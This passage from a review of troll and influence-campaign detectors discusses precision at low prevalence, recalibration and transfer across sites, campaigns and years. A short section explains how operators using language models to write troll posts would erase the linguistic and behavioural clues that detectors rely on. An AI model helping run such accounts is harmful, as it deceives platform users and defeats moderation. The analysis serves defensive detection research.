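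The researchers measured average precision, another name for the area under the precision-recall curve. It averaged 87.2% on short test sentences written to probe hate speech detectors and 40% on existing research datasets, but only 9.4% on the random tweets, where random guessing would have scored about 0.7%. Part of the fall from 40% to 9.4% occurred because hate speech is rarer in the random tweets, and average precision drops with prevalence even if a model's error rates stay the same.

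The random tweets also included difficult cases that a control group chosen for convenience may leave out. Offensive tweets that attacked no protected group were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones, and made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. In account-level detection, the equivalent would be rude users who aren't trolls. If a study compares trolls only with polite users, its reported accuracy doesn't measure how often the classifier confuses rude users with trolls.

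To catch more than 80% of the hateful tweets, moderators would have had to read at least 10% of all tweets, or 5.1 million a day in English alone. Reading 1% would have caught 20% to 40% of the hateful ones in most languages and countries. The models are old, and the language models among them were small, so newer ones would probably do better. Whole accounts also provide more evidence than single tweets.

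*TeleTwin* (2026), a simulation for testing detectors of influence campaigns on Telegram, uses measures that suit account-level detection well. It adds a campaign's channels to up to 195 ordinary ones and reports the precision among the highest-scoring channels. It also sets each detector's threshold to catch 80% of the campaign's channels, then counts how many ordinary channels on each political side the detector wrongly flags. A detector that mainly flags one side has probably learned to recognize political leaning rather than the campaign. But with so few ordinary channels, the test cannot show whether the false-positive rate would be low enough for a whole platform.

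The best ranking also depends on what reviewers want to find. *High-Coverage Blind Spots in Online Abuse Monitoring* (2026) examines which accounts to monitor for the abusive replies they receive. 25 accounts covered 75.56% of the replies previously flagged as abusive, partly because some accounts receive far more replies than others. Choosing the 25 accounts with the highest *share* of flagged replies instead made that share about 1.85 times as high in held-out data. Similarly, ranking suspected trolls by their number of offences will catch more abuse, but will favour prolific users over people who post rarely and are nearly always abusive.

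### What a study should report

Cresci and colleagues provide a checklist for bot research, and Xiao and Mayer look for leakage, dependence on particular authors and false-positive rates when they review misinformation detectors. Much of this applies to trolls as well. A reader can judge a troll detector much better if the study reports:

- how the researchers found both the trolls and the controls, and how well a rule with one or two questions does on the same data
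- the score when no operator, campaign or topic appears in both training and test sets
- the false-positive rate at the chosen threshold, with its margin of error and the number of controls
- precision and recall at several plausible prevalences
- false-positive rates for different languages, dialects and political sides
- a check by hand of accounts from the platform itself, by people who cannot see the classifier's scores

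Reviewers can roughly estimate precision by checking a few hundred randomly chosen flagged accounts by hand. Recall is much harder to check this way. In the example with a prevalence of 0.1%, the 949,100 unflagged accounts include 50 trolls, so reviewers would have to read about 19,000 accounts, on average, to find one.

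## How well detectors transfer to new communities, platforms and years

Most published scores come from testing a detector on accounts from the same community, platform and period as its training data. A moderator who wants to use it on another community or platform, or on the same one two years later, needs to know how much accuracy it will lose.

### Four things that can change

Trolls may be rarer in the new setting. This change is the easiest to correct, because it affects how likely a flagged account is to be a troll but not the order in which the classifier ranks accounts. If π₁ is the share of trolls in the training data and π₂ is the share on the new platform, then:

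new odds = old odds × [π₂ / (1 − π₂)] / [π₁ / (1 − π₁)]

A classifier trained on equal numbers of trolls and normal users might give an account a 90% chance of being a troll, or odds of 9 to 1. On a platform where 1% of accounts are trolls, the odds become 9 × 1/99, or 0.09, and the chance falls to 8.3%. This correction, known as recalibration, requires an estimate of the share of trolls on the new platform but no retraining.

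The mix of ordinary accounts may also differ. A detector that treats new accounts as suspicious might wrongly flag 10% of normal users who joined in the past month and 2% of everyone else. If newcomers make up 20% of normal users, the overall false-positive rate is 3.6%. On a young platform where they make up 80%, it is 8.4%. The platform can calculate this rate from join dates, without labelling any accounts, and can set a stricter threshold for newcomers. But this works only if the training data included enough newcomers to measure the 10% rate.

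Recalibration helps little when trolls behave differently from those in the training data. If an employer tells its paid trolls to reply to people instead of starting threads, a detector that treats starting threads as a sign of trolling will give them low scores. Lowering the threshold would catch some of them but also flag many ordinary users with equally low scores, so the detector needs to be retrained on new examples of trolls.

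Finally, the same post can count as trolling in one community and not in another. On a gaming forum, telling a friend who has just lost that his hands are useless is ordinary teasing. On a support forum for people recovering from strokes, the same remark could get its author banned. The post's features are identical on both forums, so adjusting the classifier's scores cannot produce the right answer on both. The classifier needs labels from the second forum to learn what its moderators object to.

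These changes usually occur together. An AUC measured on a new site reflects all of them except a change in the share of trolls.

### Three news sites

In their study of bans, Cheng and colleagues also tested each site's classifier on the other two sites. The table gives the AUC for classifiers that used all the features from a user's first ten posts.

| Tested on | Trained on CNN | Trained on IGN | Trained on Breitbart |
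|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| IGN | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Breitbart | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The classifiers' average AUC was 0.82 on the site they were trained on and 0.74 on the others. This means they ranked a never-banned user above one who was later banned in 18% of pairs on their own site and 26% elsewhere. Guessing would get 50% wrong, so on other sites the classifiers kept about three-quarters of their advantage over guessing, but made over 40% more ranking errors.

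Cheng and colleagues' classifiers for CNN, IGN and Breitbart each predicted bans best on the site where they were trained. The Breitbart classifier scored eight points lower than the local one on CNN and nine points lower on IGN. Cheng and colleagues were most struck that it did nearly as well on CNN (0.76) and IGN (0.74) as on Breitbart itself (0.78). But bans on Breitbart were the hardest to predict, which lowered its score there, so comparing classifiers on the same users is fairer.

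Training on more users did not guarantee better performance on another site. The CNN data contained 18,758 users, about 16 times as many as the data from either of the other sites, but the CNN classifier did worse on IGN than the one trained on Breitbart's 1,138 users.

Classifiers based only on words and word pairs transferred badly. Their average AUC fell from 0.69 on the site they were trained on to 0.58 on other sites, a loss of more than half their advantage over random guessing. This is unsurprising, since words common in arguments about elections are of little use on a site about video games.

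Behaviour can also differ between sites. Future banned users on CNN were more likely than others to start new discussions, whereas on IGN and Breitbart they were more likely to reply to other people. A high share of replies is therefore weak evidence of a future ban on IGN and Breitbart, but weak evidence against one on CNN. Moderators also deleted about a fifth of all posts on CNN but less than 3% on the other two sites, so a user who has lost two posts out of ten is typical on CNN but unusual on IGN. Comparing each user with their own site's average would correct for the different deletion rates, but it would not fix the reply feature, whose relationship to bans reverses between sites.

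The test was easy in other ways. All three sites ran Disqus's commenting software, so they had the same buttons for voting and reporting, and the label on each site was a permanent ban. The data also came from the same 18 months. The classifiers in the table used votes, reports and deletions, so they may have transferred partly because users whom others dislike early on tend to get banned later, whatever the site. A forum without downvotes or reports could not use that pattern.

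### From one state campaign to another

*Content-Based Features Predict Social Media Influence Operations* (Alizadeh and colleagues, 2020) examined Chinese, Russian and Venezuelan campaigns on Twitter and the Russian campaign on Reddit. The researchers trained and tested classifiers month by month, using content features such as a post's word count, its timing and how it related to other material from the same period. The controls were random samples of American users, some general and some political. The tasks included detecting a campaign's posts in the next month, detecting its posts from different accounts, and applying a classifier trained on one platform to another.

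Schneider and colleagues reported macro-F1 scores from 0.74 to 0.99 across campaigns and platforms. Venezuela's campaign was the easiest to detect and Russia's the hardest. Classifiers with limited information about a campaign could still detect it fairly well the next month, but their performance declined in later months.

The same method can score anywhere between 0.74 and 0.99, which is a good reason not to judge a detector by one campaign. Princeton's school of public affairs pointed out in a summary of the work (Princeton SPIA, 2020) that the method also depends on somebody having already found recent examples of the campaign. It added that the way features combine to indicate a suspicious post changes over time and between campaigns. The results therefore support using such a classifier, with frequent retraining, to track a known campaign, but they are weaker evidence that it could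 discover a new one.

Other researchers have looked for signs that all campaigns share. *Inductive detection of Influence Operations via Graph Learning* (2023) selected indicators that were not specific to any one operation, combined them with the network of accounts, and trained and tested models across Russian, Chinese and Iranian operations. It reports that the models generalised well from one operation to another. Tian and Rizoiu found something similar on Twitter, where behaviour learned from any one of the four campaigns they studied separated the accounts of the other three from ordinary users almost perfectly.

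A test of this kind changes the trolls but may keep the same ordinary users. If so, a classifier can succeed by recognising the ordinary users from its training data. It could do much worse on a platform with different ordinary users, as happened on Reddit, where Tian and Rizoiu's score from the Chinese campaign almost exactly reversed the ranking.

Mixed groups of campaigns also seem to be harder to detect. Ezzeddine and colleagues' behavioural method had an AUC of about 90% on Russian accounts from 2016 but 80% on accounts active around the 2020 US election, most of which belonged to campaigns linked to Iran, Cuba and Uganda. The 2020 accounts wrote 90% of their tweets in English, so a change of language can hardly explain the drop. But the two samples differ in year, campaign and size, and it is unclear from the scores which of these mattered.

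### A Russian-troll model on live accounts

*Still out there* (Im, Chandrasekharan and colleagues, 2020) trained a model on Twitter's list of Russian trolls and then ran it on unlabelled accounts. It used the 2,286 listed accounts whose owners had chosen English, and 171,291 random accounts in the United States. The features covered the profile, activity, languages used, 179 very common words such as articles, and the 5,000 most frequent other words and word pairs.

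In cross-validation, the best of their three classifiers, a boosted decision tree, had a precision of 94.2% and a recall of 88.4%, compared with 78.5% and 83.5% for logistic regression. They still chose logistic regression for the live test because they expected a simpler model to generalise better. This was a sensible precaution, but they did not publish a comparison of the two on the live accounts.

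They then collected 39,103 accounts that had mentioned any of 57 prominent political journalists in late 2018. The model flagged 1,466 of them, or 3.7%.

This number is suspiciously large. The cross-validation scores imply that the model wrongly flagged about 0.3% of normal accounts. At that rate, it would have flagged about 120 of the live accounts if none of them had been trolls. Either well over a thousand Russian trolls were writing to these journalists, or the false-positive rate was much higher than in cross-validation. The second explanation is plausible because the mix of accounts had changed. Like the trolls, people who tweet at political journalists talk about politics far more than random Americans do. A false-positive rate of 2% would account for more than half of the flags.

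Im and colleagues acknowledged that with these accounts "we have left the world of ground truth", and asked three co-authors, all undergraduates, to check a sample. The three first spent over 12 hours studying tweets by known Russian trolls. They then looked at 50 flagged and 50 unflagged accounts in random order, without being told how many the model had flagged. They examined each account's profile and 20 latest tweets, and rated how likely it was to be a Russian troll on a scale from 1 to 5.

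Their agreement was moderate (an alpha of 0.51). At least two of the three rated 35 of the 50 flagged accounts (70%) above 3. Im and colleagues multiplied this by the 3.7% of accounts that were flagged, and estimated that 2.6% of the accounts were Russian trolls. Requiring an average rating above 3 would leave only 25 of the 50 confirmed and reduce the estimate to 1.9%. With a sample of 50, the 70% could easily be anywhere from 56% to 81%.

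A bigger problem is that the raters' criteria were much the same as the model's features. The criteria included a recently created account, an abnormal number of tweets and nothing but political content, and the features included account age, tweets per day and political vocabulary. A retired American who had joined Twitter in 2017 and spent all day arguing about the president could meet the criteria and also be flagged by the model. The flagged accounts used the hashtags #MAGA and #TrumpResign almost equally often, and more than twice as often as a comparison group of unflagged accounts. That pattern fits Russian trolls, who posed as supporters of both sides, but a group of very active American partisans would show it too.

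Independent evidence was scarce. By 13 January 2019, Twitter had suspended four of the 1,466 accounts and another eight no longer existed. Only a short time had passed, so this does not show that the rest were not trolls. Im and colleagues argue that platforms, which have private data, should be able to find such accounts at least as well as outsiders can.

### Between Gab and Twitter

Das and colleagues tested whether a detector of hateful users trained on one platform would work on a new one without any labels from it. They compared AGNN, which combines text with the connections between accounts, with a classifier that used only text. The table also gives the scores after training on small and large shares of the new platform's own labels. All scores are macro-F1.

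| Tested on | Labels used for training | Text and connections | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gab | Twitter's only | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Gab | 5% of Gab's (about 40 accounts) | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Gab | 80% of Gab's (about 640) | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Twitter | Gab's only | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Twitter | 5% of Twitter's (about 250) | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Twitter | 80% of Twitter's (about 4,000) | 0.79 | 0.76 |

A text classifier trained on Twitter worked almost perfectly on Gab, but one trained on Gab did very badly on Twitter. Das and colleagues explain that people on Twitter often use offensive words without being hateful. Hateful and other users there had each written roughly one post containing a term from the researchers' slur list. A classifier that learned on Gab to associate such words with hateful users would therefore flag many Twitter users who merely swear.

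The text classifier trained on Gab had a precision of only 22% for hateful users on Twitter, partly because only 11% of the labelled users there were hateful, compared with about 53% on Gab. With the same error rates, its precision would have been 72% on Gab's mix of users. But the classifier also missed more than half of the hateful users on Twitter and wrongly flagged about one in five of the others. Recalibration could not solve both problems, because a stricter threshold would reduce the false flags but miss even more hateful users.

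AGNN's performance fell less in the move to Twitter, even though its links represented follows on Gab and retweets on Twitter. This suggests that hateful users connect to similar kinds of people on both platforms. The similarity may be partly due to the sampling, which in both cases started from people who used listed terms and followed the network outwards.

### How far a few new labels go

In the same table, AGNN did better on Gab when trained with about 40 labelled Gab accounts than with nearly 5,000 from Twitter. On Twitter, its result with 250 local labels was within a point of its result with 4,000. AGNN can work with so few labels because it also learns from the unlabelled accounts around the labelled ones, of which there were about 47,000 on Gab.

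A text classifier needs more training accounts. It scored lower when trained on 40 Gab accounts than when trained on Twitter, and it needed about 80 to match its Twitter-trained score. BERT, a larger language model fine-tuned for the task, scored only 0.63 with 40 Gab accounts and 0.76 with 640. Newer language models are far more capable than BERT and may well learn from fewer examples.

Forty labels like these may take more work to collect than the number suggests. The annotators had read every post by each user, and about half of the labelled users were hateful because the sampling had targeted hateful users. If trolls make up 1% of a platform, a random sample of 40 accounts has a 67% chance of containing none, so finding the first few dozen trolls may take much more work than labelling them.

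### Features that do not exist on the new platform

Some features that a detector uses on one platform have no equivalent on another. Schneider and colleagues point out that Reddit and TikTok often lack the kind of follower network that researchers use on X. Filling in the missing values with zeros would make every Reddit account appear to have no followers, which a detector trained on X might treat as a sign of a troll. GraphSAGE can process a network that wasn't in its training data, but only if the accounts have the same set of features as the training accounts.

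When a new platform lacks a feature that a detector uses, researchers can sometimes substitute a similar one. *ALETHEIA* links two accounts on X when one retweets the other, and on Reddit when one opens a thread with the same title as the other's. Both actions pass on the same material, but only a retweet identifies its source, so the same feature can mean different things on the two platforms.

Detectors based on the order of actions face a similar problem. Schneider and colleagues' detectors treat a comment on an opening post and a reply to another comment as separate actions, a distinction that X does not formally make. The researchers consider it plausible to adapt the detectors to other platforms, but say that this will require redefining the states and actions and will depend on how finely each platform records events.

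Researchers may also be unable to obtain a feature that exists on the platform, as happened with the text of ordinary users' tweets in *ALETHEIA*. The system's high scores on five X campaigns come from training and testing within each campaign. They show that one design can work on several campaigns when labelled accounts are available for each, which is easier than using a detector trained on one campaign to find another.

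Text and timestamps are attractive for a general detector because almost every platform has them, but the results from Gab and Twitter show that the same words can have different meanings on different platforms. Posting times need adjusting for time zones and for how active ordinary users are. Connections between accounts vary most in form from platform to platform, but they transferred best between Gab and Twitter once the researchers had found something on each platform to serve as a link.

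### Trolls in later years

Few researchers test whether their detectors still work on newer data. Xiao and Mayer reviewed methods for detecting misinformation, including methods that classify accounts, and found that fewer than 10% had been tested on current data and fewer than 5% in real time. Performance dropped steeply in the few real-time tests.

Xiao and Mayer also reran a 2021 classifier of true and false news articles. It was 99.5% accurate on its original collection, but only 73% accurate on genuine Reuters articles from May 2023 and 67% on genuine *New York Times* articles. The test used articles rather than accounts, and the sources had changed as well as the year, but it shows that a classifier with a near-perfect score can do much worse on later material.

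The Russian trolls on Twitter show one reason for such drops. The word that best distinguished them from other users was "fukushima2015", which appeared 12,498 times in the trolls' tweets and once in those of the 171,291 control accounts. In cross-validation, some of the accounts that used it would be in the training data and others in the test data, so a classifier that learned the word would score higher. But the word would be useless for finding trolls in 2018, because they had moved on to other subjects. The trolls' use of Russian may have become outdated as a signal just as quickly. Two short Russian words were among the five most distinctive terms in the training data, but less than 0.1% of the tweets by the accounts that Im and colleagues flagged in 2018 were in Russian.

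A researcher can get a more realistic score by training on data from before a certain date and testing on later data. Das and colleagues applied their Gab model to 21 monthly snapshots of the site, but this was not such a test because they had trained the model on data from the whole period. They checked ten of the users it labelled hateful and agreed with eight of the labels. A sample this small is compatible with a precision anywhere from about 49% to 94%.

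Individual users also change. Cheng and colleagues tried to predict bans from five consecutive posts at different points in each user's history, and the predictions were less accurate the further the posts were from the ban. A score computed when someone joins therefore needs updating, even if the classifier stays the same.

### Accounts run by language models

Language models can now write an account's posts and decide when and where to publish them. Troll accounts run this way behave differently from the human-run ones a detector was trained on, and the difference affects some of the detector's features much more than others.

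Features that detect traces of a foreign language are the most vulnerable to language models. Im and colleagues included 179 common words as features because people who learned English later in life use words such as "the" differently from native speakers. These features alone gave an AUC of 0.86. An operator in St Petersburg who has a language model write or correct the posts no longer leaves these traces. The subject of the posts is harder to disguise, since a campaign to discredit a politician eventually has to mention that politician.

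Schneider and colleagues argue that behaviour will remain useful evidence for longer than text, because a pattern of actions is harder to fake than a paragraph. This is reasonable, but their data end in 2018 and cannot confirm it, and neither of the evasions they simulated resembles a language model told to behave like a regular forum member. The trolls they studied rarely replied to anyone, perhaps because replying to strangers takes employees' time, but a language model can do it for almost nothing. If operators use language models this way, the most useful behavioural clue could disappear along with the linguistic ones.

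Text from a language model is sometimes easier to classify than text written by people. The old news classifier that did badly on real newspaper articles was 93.9% accurate on 250 texts from ChatGPT. But operators can change their model or its instructions at any time, so a detector that recognises the style of one chatbot may not work for long.

New labels are the obvious remedy, but they must identify trolls rather than machine-written text. Many ordinary people also use language models to translate or polish what they write. A detector trained to separate machine-written accounts from human ones would flag an honest immigrant who uses a chatbot to correct her English, and miss a troll who writes his own insults. The training data would need AI-assisted accounts among both the trolls and the ordinary users.

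### General signals or local models?

One way to deal with these changes is to look for behavioural signals that trolls show everywhere. A platform could use a detector built on such signals from its first day, before anyone has labelled an account. On the three news sites, the detectors that combined behaviour with other users' reactions kept far more of their accuracy than those based on words. The network-based detector also transferred from Gab to Twitter much better than the text-based one, and state campaigns on Twitter closely resembled each other.

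The alternative is to train a model for each community and keep retraining it. Local classifiers performed best on all three news sites, and 40 local labels helped AGNN more than thousands from another platform did. A local model can also learn its own moderators' definition of a troll, which no general signal can capture.

Most results that favour general signals come from moves in which something important stayed the same, such as the commenting software or the platform. The reversed ranking on Reddit shows what can happen when it does not. Local labels are therefore safer wherever a platform has the resources to collect them, and a general detector is most useful for deciding which accounts to label first.

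If 1% of a platform's accounts are trolls and an imported detector has a precision of 16%, moderators who read 250 flagged accounts would find about 40 trolls, compared with two or three among 250 random accounts. But if they labelled only flagged accounts, the training data for a new local model would include none of the trolls that the imported detector had missed. They would also need to label accounts that users had reported and a random sample of the rest, and to repeat the labelling as the trolls changed.
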